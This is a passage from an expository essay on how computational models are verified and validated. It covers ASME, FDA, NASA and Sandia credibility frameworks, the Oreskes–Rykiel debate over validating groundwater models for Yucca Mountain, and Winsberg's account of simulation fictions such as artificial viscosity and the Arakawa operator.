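V&V 20 gives a range and leaves the user to decide whether it is acceptable. An earlier proposal by Coleman and Stern, which Oberkampf and Trucano describe, counted a model as validated if the comparison error was smaller than the combined uncertainty. Under that rule, a worse experiment makes it easier for a model to pass. With the numbers above and k = 2, the model passes, since 5 is less than 7.5. If the team bought better instruments and reduced the input and data uncertainties to 1 each, the limit would fall to 3.5, and the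 same model with the same comparison error would fail. Under V&V 20, the better experiment would narrow the range to between 1.5 and 8.5.

The procedure has two main weaknesses. It is only as good as the uncertainty estimates, which Youden's list suggests are often too small, and it applies to only one quantity at one test point. A 2024 supplement, VVUQ 20.1, combines many points and quantities and allows for errors that they share, according to ASME (2026). Neither method can determine how large the error will be under other conditions. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories distinguish "traveling" uncertainties, which belong to the model and go with it to its next use, from those that belong only to the test. Doubt about α, for example, is a traveling uncertainty, while a thermometer's error affects only the test.

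### When the result is close to a safety limit

Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, applied the V&V 20 methods to a simplified medical device, a tube with a throat 4 mm wide that opens suddenly into a wider section. Blood cells can burst if the shear stress in such a device is too high, so the researchers wanted to know whether it stayed below the damaging level at flows of roughly 2 and 4 litres a minute. They had five sets of measurements from three laboratories.

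To estimate the input uncertainty, they raised and lowered the flow rate, the viscosity and the inlet turbulence one at a time, which took seven runs, including one with all three at their average values. The turbulence was by far the least certain input, with an uncertainty of 65% at the lower flow and 86% at the higher one. The model failed a statistical test that directly compared the simulated and measured stresses at both flows.

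The researchers argued that this test was too strict where the stress was far below the danger level. They proposed comparing the model's error with its distance from that level. The FDA's *A “Threshold-based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2024) presents the method as a tool for device makers, although the agency has not evaluated it for any particular use. It defines two quantities:

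E = |simulation − experiment|

Ω = |threshold − simulation|

The model passes if E is smaller than Ω and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Suppose damage begins at 600 pascals and each confidence interval extends 20 pascals either way. At one point in the device, the simulation gives 200 and the experiment 240. E is at most 60 and Ω at least 380, so the model passes. At another point, the simulation gives 560 and the experiment 570. The agreement is better, but E could be as high as 30 and Ω as low as 20, so the model fails.

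By this rule, Hariharan and colleagues' model passed at the lower flow but failed at the higher flow in places where the stress was close to the threshold. They point out that more measurements and simulation runs could turn the failure into a pass by narrowing the confidence intervals. This is true of random scatter, but extra runs would not remove a bias they all shared, such as one caused by a poor turbulence model.

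The FDA also used the nozzle to compare modellers with each other. Malinauskas et al. (2017) summarise the exercise, in which more than 20 independent groups simulated the nozzle and a centrifugal blood pump that several laboratories had tested. The simulated velocities disagreed with the measured ones most often where the flow separates from the wall, for example just downstream of the nozzle's throat. Errors there matter because blood moves slowly and lingers in separated flow, and Goodin and Taskin (2026) explain in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* that clots are more likely to form under these conditions. A group that had checked its program only in the smooth flow upstream would have had little warning of these errors.

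### More evidence for riskier decisions

V&V 20 does not specify how much evidence a decision needs. ASME addressed this for medical devices in V&V 40, published in 2018, and added a worked example on knee implants in 2026. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure. The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering it. The manufacturer then assesses the model risk, which depends on model influence (how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong). The higher the risk, the more rigorous the verification and validation have to be.

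Goodin and Taskin use the FDA's benchmark blood pump as an example, imagining it as an implant that supports a failing heart. The manufacturer must show that the pump destroys acceptably few red blood cells over its whole operating range, from 2 to 6 litres a minute. It tests the pump at three operating conditions and relies on simulation alone for two more, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a patient with a bad pump might need surgery to replace it, and the model risk is therefore 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

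At this level, the manufacturer has to estimate the discretisation error in both the velocity and the cell damage. It also has to measure the flow with a blood substitute and the cell damage with pig or human blood, repeating the tests five times at each condition. It sets the limit by running the same damage test on a pump that doctors already use, and it uses Monte Carlo sampling to allow for uncertain inputs.

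The results in this example are hypothetical. At the first tested condition, the damage is clearly below the limit. At the other two, the uncertainty is large enough that the damage might exceed the limit. The analysts accept the model's prediction at one untested condition and reject it at the other. Even the accepted prediction depends on assuming that the model's error there is similar to its error at the first tested condition. The analysts conclude that the model isn't credible over the whole range and that the manufacturer needs other evidence, such as animal tests.

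*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* (Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues, 2022) applied the same framework to a real model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. The consequence of a wrong answer was again high, since a badly chosen pump speed could cause clots or even death. But the model's influence was low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow, so the risk was rated 3. According to Goodin and Taskin, the errors on two textbook flows were below 2.4%. In six validation experiments, agreement was worst at high pump speed. The evidence met the targets for a medium-risk model but would have fallen short for a riskier use. Lowering the risk rating because of later tests is reasonable only if those tests happen and can catch the model's mistakes.

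The FDA's 2023 guidance follows V&V 40 but accepts a wider range of evidence. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that manufacturers validate their models with new, well-controlled bench tests. The guidance lists eight kinds of evidence, including comparisons with patients, calibration results and arguments that the model is plausible. It recommends that every submission include code verification, an estimate of numerical error and either validation results or some other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. That last option is a considerable concession, because a manufacturer can argue that a model is plausible without any data to compare it against, and Viceconti and colleagues insist that validation requires such data.

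For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer defines several levels of rigour and chooses one that suits the risk. For bench tests, the lowest level might be a single sample and the highest a statistically meaningful number. The FDA doesn't say which level is high enough, and the final decision depends on engineering and clinical judgement. The guidance covers only models built on physics or other first principles, not purely statistical or machine-learned ones.

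### Grading the evidence at NASA and Sandia

NASA issued its own standard for models, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, following the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers had assessed the damage to the shuttle's wing during the flight with a model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit it. Under the standard, analysts grade a model from 0 to 4 on a list of factors and report the grades to the decision-maker. Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model, from 2007, has grades from 0 to 3 for six elements: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty. NASA's original list was broader and included the model's history of use and the qualifications of the people running it.

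| Framework | Edition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 20 | 2009, reaffirmed 2021 | A range for the model's error at a test point |
| ASME V&V 40 | 2018 | Evidence targets that depend on risk |
| FDA guidance | 2023 | A credibility report for a device submission |
| NASA-STD-7009 | 7009B, 2024 | Grades from 0 to 4 on a list of factors |
| Sandia's maturity model | 2007, with later revisions | Grades from 0 to 3 on six elements |

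Grades like these quickly show a decision-maker where the evidence is thin. They are also easy to misread. Sandia's grades describe how thoroughly a team has tested its model, so a model can earn high grades even if the tests showed it to be inaccurate. In 1996 Sargent objected to deciding validity by adding up scores. He argued that scores make subjective judgements look objective and that nobody knows where to set the pass mark. He also warned that a model can pass overall despite a defect that needs fixing, and that a good score may make people overconfident. NASA and Sandia avoid some of these problems by reporting separate grades and setting no universal pass mark. But their grades still make subjective judgements look objective, and so does the risk scale in V&V 40, since somebody has to judge what counts as "high" influence.

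### Parker's defence of adequacy for purpose

All these frameworks assess a model for a particular use. The philosopher Wendy Parker has given the fullest defence of this approach. In a 2009 paper on climate models, she argued that scientists should ask whether a good match with observations supports a narrow hypothesis, for example that the model is adequate for projecting the change in global average temperature to within a certain margin. In her view, it makes little sense to ask whether the match confirms that the model is true, because scientists already know that these models are false in many respects.

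A match between a model's results and observations supports the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a purpose if an adequate model would probably produce the match and an inadequate one probably wouldn't. Getting last century's average temperature right might be good evidence that a model is adequate for one use and almost irrelevant to another, such as projecting rainfall in a particular valley. Scientists need an argument that connects the test to the use, and Parker thinks this argument is often hard to make.

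In 2020 she extended the view to models in general, arguing that adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how the model relates to its target. A more realistic model can therefore be a worse choice. An engineer comparing thousands of repository layouts may be better off with a simple heat formula than with a simulation that takes a week for each. Parker also distinguishes a model that happens to serve its purpose once from one that would do so reliably across a class of uses. For example, the faulty copper-bar program was only two degrees off for the uninsulated one-metre bar, which is adequate if the user can tolerate an error of three degrees. For the two-metre bar, it would give 86 °C when the real temperature would be 64 °C.

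Parker's account is persuasive about what to test. It is less helpful about how to get the evidence when nobody can observe the outcome before making the decision, and Oreskes and her colleagues object that calling a model "adequate" assumes what its users need to show. Parker's answer is to work indirectly, by finding out what a model would have to get right to serve the purpose and then testing whether it does.

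This works fairly well for temperature at Olkiluoto. Rutqvist and Tsang's higher peak was six degrees below the 100 °C limit, so with their inputs, the model is adequate for checking that limit as long as it doesn't underestimate the peak by more than six degrees. Heating experiments in the same kind of rock and clay can test the parts of the model that determine the peak, even though they can't reproduce a thousand years of heating. Damage to the rock is harder to assess because the inputs are less certain and, without a stated limit on acceptable damage, there is no margin against which to judge the model's error. In that case, Parker's approach can identify what evidence is missing but can't substitute for it.

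The evidence for some military simulations is weaker still. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, a study for the US Defense Department, observes that for some models the best available check is whether they accurately reflect the judgement of particular experts. Such a check might show that a model is adequate for working out what those experts' beliefs imply, but it gives no independent reason to trust the model's prediction of who would win a war. Davis recommends that the people who approve a model for a study specify which conclusions the analysts may and may not draw from it. If the sponsor won't pay for enough testing, Davis would have the analysts reduce the scope of the study or make weaker claims.

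## The open-system argument: models of nature cannot be verified or validated

The engineering frameworks all assume that a team can validate a model if it defines the model's intended use narrowly and runs enough tests. In the early 1990s, several earth scientists and a philosopher denied that this holds for models of nature. Their main examples were models of groundwater, which is the most likely route for radioactive material to escape from a leaking repository.

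### What regulators wanted at Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy was then studying Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a site for high-level nuclear waste. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, describes the task of such projects as keeping radioactive material away from people for at least 10,000 years, and preferably for 100,000 to a million. Agencies also had a legal reason to want tested models. In *Ohio v. EPA* (1986), a federal appeals court found the government liable because it had not tried to find out how reliable its model of power plant emissions was.

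Agencies therefore asked for "validated" models. Nordstrom, a geochemist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), collected their definitions:

| Agency | Year | What validation establishes |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1982 | The model and code represent the actual processes well |
| US Department of Energy | 1986 | The code or model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world" |
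| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1990 | The model is a correct representation of the process or system |
| Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate | 1993 | The code is applicable to the specific repository |
| IAEA | 2007 | Whether the model is an adequate representation of the real system |

Nordstrom points out that anyone who knew the real processes well enough to confirm that a model represented them correctly would hardly need the model. The IAEA's 2007 wording is much weaker, and the agency adds that people disagree about how far validation is possible, particularly for radioactive material moving underground over long periods.

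The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft made the first well-known case against validating models in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992). They used models of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California to argue that calibration never singles out one model and that validation is futile. They wanted hydrologists to replace "validation" and "verification" with terms like "model testing" and "history matching". In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the USGS told staff to adopt this vocabulary and noted that changing the terms does not affect how much confidence a model deserves.

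### Why nature does not allow proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) gave the fullest version of the argument a year later in their *Science* paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They start from the Latin root of "verify", which means "true", and argue that to call a model verified is to say it has been shown to be true. That is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. Arithmetic is closed because its results follow from the meanings of the symbols.

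Their everyday example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out. The statement looks false until you learn that the person's mother has died. It was an honest statement of intent that left out something nobody had foreseen.

Models of nature are open in the same way, partly because their inputs are incomplete. A groundwater model needs a value in every grid cell for how easily water passes through the rock, but geologists have measured this at only a few places. Drilling more holes would help up to a point, but closely spaced holes can change how the water flows. Oreskes and colleagues observe that knowing the values perfectly would require mining out the whole region.

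Small-scale measurements also don't scale up in a simple way. Grid cells can be tens of metres or even kilometres across, while most samples are far smaller. Suppose a block consists of flat layers, half of them with a conductivity of 1 and half with a conductivity of 100. The block's conductivity is 50.5 for water flowing along the layers but about 2 for water flowing across them. A modeller with perfect measurements of both rocks would still need to know how the layers lie.

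Finally, the data depend on inference. Many rocks show signs of disequilibrium, but many geochemical models assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the surrounding water, because nobody has measured the reaction rates. Instruments also rely on assumptions. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, recall a US congressional hearing at which satellite and balloon data seemed to contradict climate models that showed greenhouse warming, though the models turned out to be more reliable than the data.

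"Open" does not mean "bad". Oreskes (2003), in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, gives the example of poker, which is a closed system only if nobody cheats, although it looks perfectly closed because everyone knows which cards are in the deck.

### Several models, the same data

Because natural systems are open, a modeller whose prediction fails may not be able to tell which assumption is at fault. This is known as the Duhem problem. Oreskes and colleagues think a successful prediction creates a worse difficulty, because more than one model can produce the same output. Scientists call this nonuniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination.

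The uninsulated copper bar shows how thorough it can be. If its sides lose heat to the air at a rate β, the temperature is

T = 20 + 100 sin(πx/L) exp(−(απ²/L² + β)t)

where L is the length of the bar. For a bar of fixed length, only the sum απ²/L² + β affects the temperature. A modeller can therefore raise the diffusivity, lower the heat loss to compensate, and get the same result:

| Diffusivity α | Heat loss β | One-metre bar after 1,000 s | Two-metre bar after 1,000 s |
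|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook value | Textbook value | 41 °C | 64 °C |
| 29% higher | Half | 41 °C | 74 °C |
| 59% higher | None | 41 °C | 88 °C |

Even temperature readings taken every second at every point of the one-metre bar would agree with all three models. But one reading from a two-metre bar would distinguish them, because doubling the length cuts the first term to a quarter and leaves β unchanged. A different pattern of starting temperatures on the original bar would also distinguish them.

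Oreskes and colleagues claim more than this example supports. They hold that the available data always underdetermine a model's results, and that modellers can choose between equally good fits only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal and political preference. For the bar, a cheap experiment is a better way to choose than any of these. Their own advice to test models in a wide variety of circumstances makes sense for the same reason.

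The earth is harder to experiment on, so geophysicists work out its internal structure from measurements at the surface. Bokulich and Oreskes explain that this structure varies continuously, so describing it fully would take infinitely many numbers, while the number of measurements is finite. Extra data can still narrow the range of possible explanations. Nordstrom cites work by Reed and Palandri, who started from the same conditions and calculated the same ore deposit by very different routes. No further calculation could show which route occurred in nature, but isotopes and tiny pockets of fluid trapped in the rock might.

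Nonuniqueness also allows errors to cancel, as they nearly did in the faulty copper-bar program. Code verification would have caught that mistake, but it would not catch two wrong physical assumptions that cancel, such as too high a diffusivity and too little heat loss. Oreskes and colleagues say there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled.

### What a good match shows

If the person in the earlier example is at home working on the paper, we can't conclude that it is raining, because the person may have decided to work despite good weather. Drawing that conclusion would be a mistake called affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues say modellers make this mistake when they reason that a correct model would match the data, their model matches the data, and therefore their model is correct.

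A match between a model's results and observations confirms the model, which makes it more probable without proving it. Confirmation gets stronger as the observations become more numerous and varied, whereas verification, as Oreskes and colleagues use the word, is all or nothing. They regard laboratory tests, field tests and studies of similar natural sites as confirmation, whatever the people doing them call it.

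In later papers Oreskes used Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy to make the same point. It predicted planetary positions better than Copernicus's system did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later. *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (Oreskes 1998) remarks that users of Ptolemy's system would have had every right to call it validated if computers and the word had existed. This is a good argument against inferring that a model is true because its predictions match observations. But it also shows that a false model can be reliable for a particular use, which is all that Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose requires.

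Oreskes and colleagues also distinguish a code from a site-specific model. MODFLOW, a widely used groundwater program, might count as valid in the limited sense that it has no known flaws. But it is a template that doesn't represent any real place until someone enters that place's properties. The results then depend on those inputs, and a valid code doesn't make the inputs accurate. The Department of Energy's phrase "the code or model" ignores this distinction.

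Calibration makes a match even weaker as evidence. Some hydrologists split their data, adjust the model to fit the first part, then compare it with the second part and call this step "verification". According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the second part poorly and the modellers adjust the parameters again, so the second step is just more calibration. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if it fits what people can observe, whether or not it is true. Oreskes and colleagues say a calibrated model has only "forced empirical adequacy".

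In river models, for example, modellers often have to set the roughness of the bed near a joining tributary far higher than the size of its grains would suggest. Bokulich and Oreskes explain that the extra roughness makes up for turbulence and sideways flow that a one-dimensional model leaves out. Raising the copper bar's diffusivity made up for missing heat loss in the same way. A value fitted at one junction can work well there, but there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

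The phrase does not fit every calibrated model, though. If a team withholds some data from calibration, predicts them and reports the first comparison without further adjustment, calibration has not forced any agreement with those data.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that they guide further research. A model can strengthen a hypothesis that already has other support, expose problems in another model, or show which measurement would help most. Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful for challenging existing ideas, and that a scientist asked to validate a predetermined result should be suspicious.

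### Do engineers mean what the critics attack?

Engineers who use the US Department of Defense's definition of validation can reply that they measure a model's accuracy, which can be poor, and don't claim to prove the model true. That reply doesn't work for the definitions that nuclear agencies used. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 definition required a "correct representation", so Oreskes and colleagues were attacking a claim that regulators had made in writing.

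Their case against "verification" is weaker. They accept that the mathematical parts of a model are closed and may be verifiable, and Roache applies the word only to those parts. They object that a match with an exact solution, which they would call "bench-marking", covers only the conditions of that solution, while simulations are meant to go beyond them. But manufactured solutions largely avoid that limit, and the difficulty of testing every option is practical and unrelated to the openness of nature. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, accordingly hold that verification can achieve a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

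A more serious objection is that the argument proves too much. If a match with observations can never verify a model because some unknown factor might be at work, then it can't verify the law of gravity or the result of a laboratory experiment either. Oreskes and colleagues accept that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind," and add only that this is more obvious for complex hypotheses, such as numerical models. The purely logical part of the argument therefore gives no reason to trust simulations less than other science, or one simulation less than another. Such comparisons depend on how much confirmation each has, which the 1994 paper offers no way to measure.

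Three French hydrologists, de Marsily, Combes and Goblet, had made a similar complaint about Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. Andréassian (2023) summarises their position in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. They pointed out that groundwater models rest essentially on the conservation of mass and on Darcy's law, which relates flow to pressure. They thought it excessive to give up thorough testing because the philosopher Karl Popper had said that theories can only be refuted, and they wanted "engineering confidence" rather than certainty. The two principles are a good reason to trust the equations, but they don't give the conductivity of unsampled rock or next century's rainfall, and these gaps make the models open.

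### Rykiel's reply, and the question of who decides

The ecologist Edward Rykiel gave the most detailed defence of the word "validation" in *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel 1996). He defines a validated model as one that meets specified performance requirements for its intended use. The modeller has to state the purpose, the criteria and the context, which includes all the model's assumptions. A model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens that leaves out eruptions, for example, could be validated only for the periods between them. Rykiel agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that passing such a test does not establish the model's underlying theory.

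Rykiel also doubts that new words would help and would rather educate the audience. The dictionary gives "confirm" as a synonym of "validate", so a lay reader may take both as the same assurance. Ecologists use "succession" in a technical sense, for the way one plant community replaces another, and nobody expects them to give it up because the public understands it differently.

The critics answer that the problem is how the audience understands the word. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, argue that the public has its own understanding of "valid", whatever caveats modellers add. Nordstrom compares two hypothetical models for the same job, one labelled "provisionally accepted" and the other "validated". He thinks most people would feel safer with the second, although some defenders of the word say the two labels mean the same thing. His view of how people would react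 is plausible, but he cites no survey.

Oreskes describes how local officials misunderstood flood forecasts for Grand Forks, North Dakota. In 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two flood outlooks for the town, of 47.5 and 49 feet, with disclaimers. Officials treated the numbers as facts, and the town prepared for up to 51 feet. The river crested at 54.11 feet, causing $1–2 billion in damage. The case supports the critics' view that caveats get lost. But the word "validated" played no part in it, which suggests that banning the word is not enough, because a bare number can mislead people just as badly.

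The vocabulary may affect scientists as well. Oreskes and colleagues say they had never seen a paper that reported, "the empirical data invalidate this model." They also cite a plan for Yucca Mountain in which the first step of validation was a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations. *Wrong, but Useful*, a 2013 study of epidemic modelling, describes a validity test in which the modellers took agreement as success and blamed disagreement on local conditions or gaps in the data, but never said what result would have counted as failure. Nordstrom recalls that the final phase of an international project at the Stripa mine in Sweden became a validation exercise. The project turned down his group's proposal to keep investigating the source of the salt in the groundwater because the work didn't fit the programme. Nordstrom had an interest in the decision, but it shows that a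 validation programme can displace research into how a site works.

In practice the two sides recommend much the same thing. Oreskes and colleagues want modellers to report how precisely a model fits the data and to use words like "good" or "poor". Rykiel wants them to give general audiences performance measures instead of just declaring a model valid. Institutions use different terms. In a 2007 report, the National Academies called the 1994 argument persuasive and preferred "evaluation". The EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* prefers "corroboration", while ASME and the FDA still use "validation".

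Changing the label leaves open who decides what counts as adequate. The Sandia researchers who wrote the Yucca Mountain plan asked only that a model be good enough for its job, which was to show that the site met federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues reply that this assumes the rules are adequate. They also quote the hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang, who noted that if the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, one has to change the criterion to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". They ask to whom the new criterion must be acceptable.

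Somebody has to set a limit for any safety decision, with or without a simulation, so this is no argument against validation in particular. The danger is that modellers will choose the criterion after seeing the results. Hariharan and colleagues, for example, proposed their threshold test after the FDA nozzle model had failed a stricter one. Their reasoning was sensible, but an outsider would have found it more convincing if they had proposed the test beforehand. Rykiel suggests, as a general convention, that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. If this means the interval around the measurements, noisy data would make the test easier to pass, which was also the flaw in Coleman and Stern's rule.

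### Conditions that nobody can test

Even under Rykiel's definition, the critics are partly right about repositories. A model of a whole repository may pass every test available today, but it cannot be validated for its main use. Rykiel says a model must be validated again if its context changes. Over 10,000 years the climate will change, and Oreskes and colleagues consider changes in a site's geology almost certain given enough time. Nobody can compare the model with measurements made under those conditions before deciding whether to build.

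A model that matches present-day observations can still fail later in two ways. A small error in the inputs may have no visible effect over the decades for which records exist but a large effect over millennia. The system's surroundings may also change in a way the model doesn't include, as researchers found in several post-audits of groundwater models. Such changes are even more of a problem for models of human activity. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a 2023 review of models of whole energy systems, notes that economic and political decisions are much less likely than physical systems to follow fixed laws.

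People working on Yucca Mountain replied that they could test the component models separately. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend this tiered approach for missiles, and it has the same weakness there. Nordstrom objects that the component tests are far shorter than 10,000 years, and that feedbacks between components appear only when the components are combined. Component tests are still good evidence for the peak temperature at Olkiluoto, which comes fairly early, but they are much weaker evidence for where leaked material will be after 100,000 years.

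Adding detail to the model may not help. A 1973 analysis of ecological models, which Oreskes cites, found that systematic bias fell as the number of variables grew, but that uncertainty rose because each new variable brought its own measurement error. She calls this the complexity paradox: a more realistic model can be harder to test and less certain in its predictions, even as people intuitively trust it more.

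Oreskes therefore wants scientists to replace long-range forecasts with "what if" scenarios that compare possible courses of action. Rutqvist and Tsang's simulation works well in this role, since Posiva can see from the gap between its two peak temperatures that it needs to measure how easily water moves through the rock. But a scenario is still a conditional prediction. If engineers choose between spacings of 9 and 11 metres because a model predicts that the wider one would be several degrees cooler, they are relying on the model to get that difference roughly right. A comparison requires less accuracy from the model than a forecast does, since some errors affect both options equally, but the engineers still need evidence that the difference is real.

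## The piecemeal view: how scientists come to trust simulation results

Scientists can't prove a model of nature true, but they still trust some simulations far more than others. The philosopher Eric Winsberg wanted to know how they decide. Winsberg (1999) pointed out in *Sanctioning Models* that philosophers of science had mostly studied how scientists justify theories and had paid little attention to how they apply them, which looked like plain deduction. Deduction is roughly enough for the copper bar, where the heat equation and the starting temperatures together imply 57.27 °C. But many of the equations that scientists simulate have no formula for their solution, so the modeller has to change the equations to get an answer. The answer then depends on those changes as well as on the theory.

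### From fluid mechanics to a picture of a star

One of Winsberg's main examples is a simulation of convection in a red giant, an old star that may have swollen to hundreds of times the Sun's diameter. Hot gas rises through the star's outer layers, cools and sinks. Telescopes can now follow large convection cells on the surface of a nearby red giant, R Doradus, but nobody can see the flow underneath.

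Winsberg describes a simulation like this as a chain of models, and each link needs its own justification:

1. The theory is fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have a long history of successful experiments behind them.
2. The mechanical model describes the star in terms that the theory can handle, for example as a ball of compressible gas with a source of heat inside and a cooler surface. Anyone who leaves out the star's magnetic field has to argue that it matters little.
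3. The dynamical model adds this particular star's mass, composition and heat output, and the conditions at its edges. Some of these numbers come from observation and others from theories of how stars age.
4. The computational model replaces the continuous equations with a grid and adds whatever simplifications and ad hoc terms the computer needs.
5. The model of the phenomena is the researchers' interpretation of the output, in pictures, films and descriptions of how the gas circulates. They have to judge which features belong to the star and which are artefacts of the program.

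In practice modellers go back and forth between these steps, and the fourth is usually the hardest to defend. Suppose the star is 300 times as wide as the Sun and the grid has 1,000 points across it. Each cell is then about 420,000 kilometres wide, which is more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and much of the turbulence takes place inside single cells. Many programs therefore use an eddy viscosity, which represents the mixing by small eddies by treating the gas as much stickier than it is. Others have no such formula and rely on the smearing that the numerical scheme already causes. Modellers trust these substitutes mainly because they have worked for measurable flows on Earth, which are very different from the flows in a red giant.

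*Computer Simulations in Science* reports that Winsberg calls this kind of reasoning "downward" because it starts from accepted theory, "motley" because it also depends on approximations, coding tricks and hardware, and "autonomous" because observations are too scarce to settle whether the results can be trusted. It also reports Parker's objection that this description fits the physical sciences better than others. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, for example, squares of two colours on a chessboard represent people who prefer neighbours of their own colour, and even a mild preference leads to a fully segregated board. Schelling had no established theory of neighbourhoods to start from, so his model's credibility could not come from one.

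### Artificial viscosity

Some of the terms that modellers add are false, and the modellers know it. The best-known example concerns shock waves. A strong shock in air at sea level is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, far thinner than any practical grid spacing, and simple schemes produce wild oscillations around it. In 1950 John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer published a remedy, which was to add an extra pressure wherever the gas is contracting:

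q = c²ρ(Δx)²(∂u/∂x)²

Here ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity, Δx the grid spacing and c a constant of around 1 that the modeller chooses. Where the gas isn't contracting, q is zero. The extra pressure acts like friction and spreads the shock over a few grid cells, so the scheme can handle it.

No real gas behaves like this. If the grid spacing Δx is 1 millimetre, c is 1 and the air slows by 300 metres per second over three cells, the added term amounts to a viscosity several thousand times that of air. The term also depends on Δx, which is a property of the program, so the simulated gas becomes less viscous if the modeller picks a finer grid.

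Modellers have a good reason to trust results computed with artificial viscosity, even though it thickens shocks. Mass, momentum and energy have to balance across a shock, and for a given shock speed these balances determine the state of the gas behind it, whatever happens inside. If air behaves as an ideal gas with a constant heat capacity, for example, even the strongest shock can compress it only sixfold, whether the shock is a thousandth of a millimetre thick or three millimetres thick. As the grid gets finer, the artificial viscosity also vanishes wherever the flow is smooth. But it can't reproduce what happens inside a shock, and it is known to overheat the gas next to a wall that reflects one.

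Winsberg calls such components fictions. Another fiction is the "silogen" atom, an invented mixture of silicon and hydrogen. In a simulation of cracks in silicon, it joins the region modelled with quantum mechanics to the region modelled with simpler physics. Nobody believes silogen exists, but the modellers include it because they hope it will make the whole simulation more accurate.

### The Arakawa operator

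In 1955 the meteorologist Norman Phillips made the first successful simulation of the general circulation of the atmosphere. As Küppers and Lenhard (2006) recount in *From Hierarchical to Network-like Integration*, his model had only two layers, six basic equations and grid cells of more than 200,000 square kilometres. Phillips started with an atmosphere at rest, added sunlight and the Earth's rotation, and got stable wind patterns that resembled the real ones, including the westerlies. Experts had doubted that this was possible, and they judged the simulation a success solely because its flow patterns matched the observed ones.

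But after about twenty simulated days the flow began to look strange, and by the thirtieth the model was producing conditions never seen on Earth. Phillips first suspected round-off error, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device*, but the usual remedies didn't help. The cause was aliasing, in which short waves appear on the grid as longer ones.

A grid with 12 points around a circle of latitude can represent waves with up to six crests. A wave with seven crests can have exactly the same values at those points as a wave with five, which makes the two indistinguishable on the grid. The equations for air flow keep producing such waves because they multiply one wave by another. Multiplying a wave with three crests by a wave with four produces, among other things, a wave with seven, which the program treats as a wave with five. Over many time steps, this can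 feed energy into the wrong waves until they ruin the simulation.

Akio Arakawa, at the University of California, Los Angeles, designed a way of calculating the flow that keeps the wind's total kinetic energy and total enstrophy constant. Enstrophy is based on the square of the air's local spin, added up over the whole flow. Constant energy stops any wave from growing without limit. Constant enstrophy also stops the energy from piling up in the shortest waves, because a wave's enstrophy is proportional to its energy times the square of its number of crests. For example, if all the energy starts in a wave with four crests, at most 43% of it can move to a wave with six, and only if the rest moves to a wave with one.

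The real atmosphere conserves neither quantity, and some of Arakawa's colleagues thought it misguided to force a simulation to do so. He replied that he was only using constant enstrophy to make the calculation behave more realistically. He presented the idea at conferences from 1962, and by the time he published it in 1966 other modellers were already using it. James Hansen's group at NASA later adopted the scheme with a grid so coarse that barely a dozen cells covered the contiguous United States. Their model still produced a realistic circulation with a jet stream. Other groups controlled the instabilities in other ways, and nobody found a single best method.

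Arakawa's operator has a theoretical basis. For an idealised two-dimensional flow without friction, the exact equations conserve both energy and enstrophy, and the operator preserves this property, which an ordinary discretisation loses. Theory therefore explains why the scheme is stable, but modellers learned only by using it that the results would look like the Earth's atmosphere. Because modellers choose such devices partly for their effect on the results, Winsberg doubts that anyone can check the program separately from the equations.

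### Techniques with a track record

Winsberg thinks that if neither theory nor data alone can justify a simulation, much of its credibility comes from the techniques themselves. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who said that experiments "have a life of their own". Laboratory methods develop over decades, and their results can survive large changes in the surrounding theory. Just as a scientist who buys a microscope doesn't have to prove that microscopes work, an astrophysicist who uses artificial viscosity in a new simulation relies on its record in earlier ones.

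A record like this is evidence, but its strength depends on two things. The record has to include failures, because if modellers quietly drop the techniques that fail, the published record will look better than the true one. The new use also has to resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, which it did not when NASA's engineers assessed the damage to *Columbia*.

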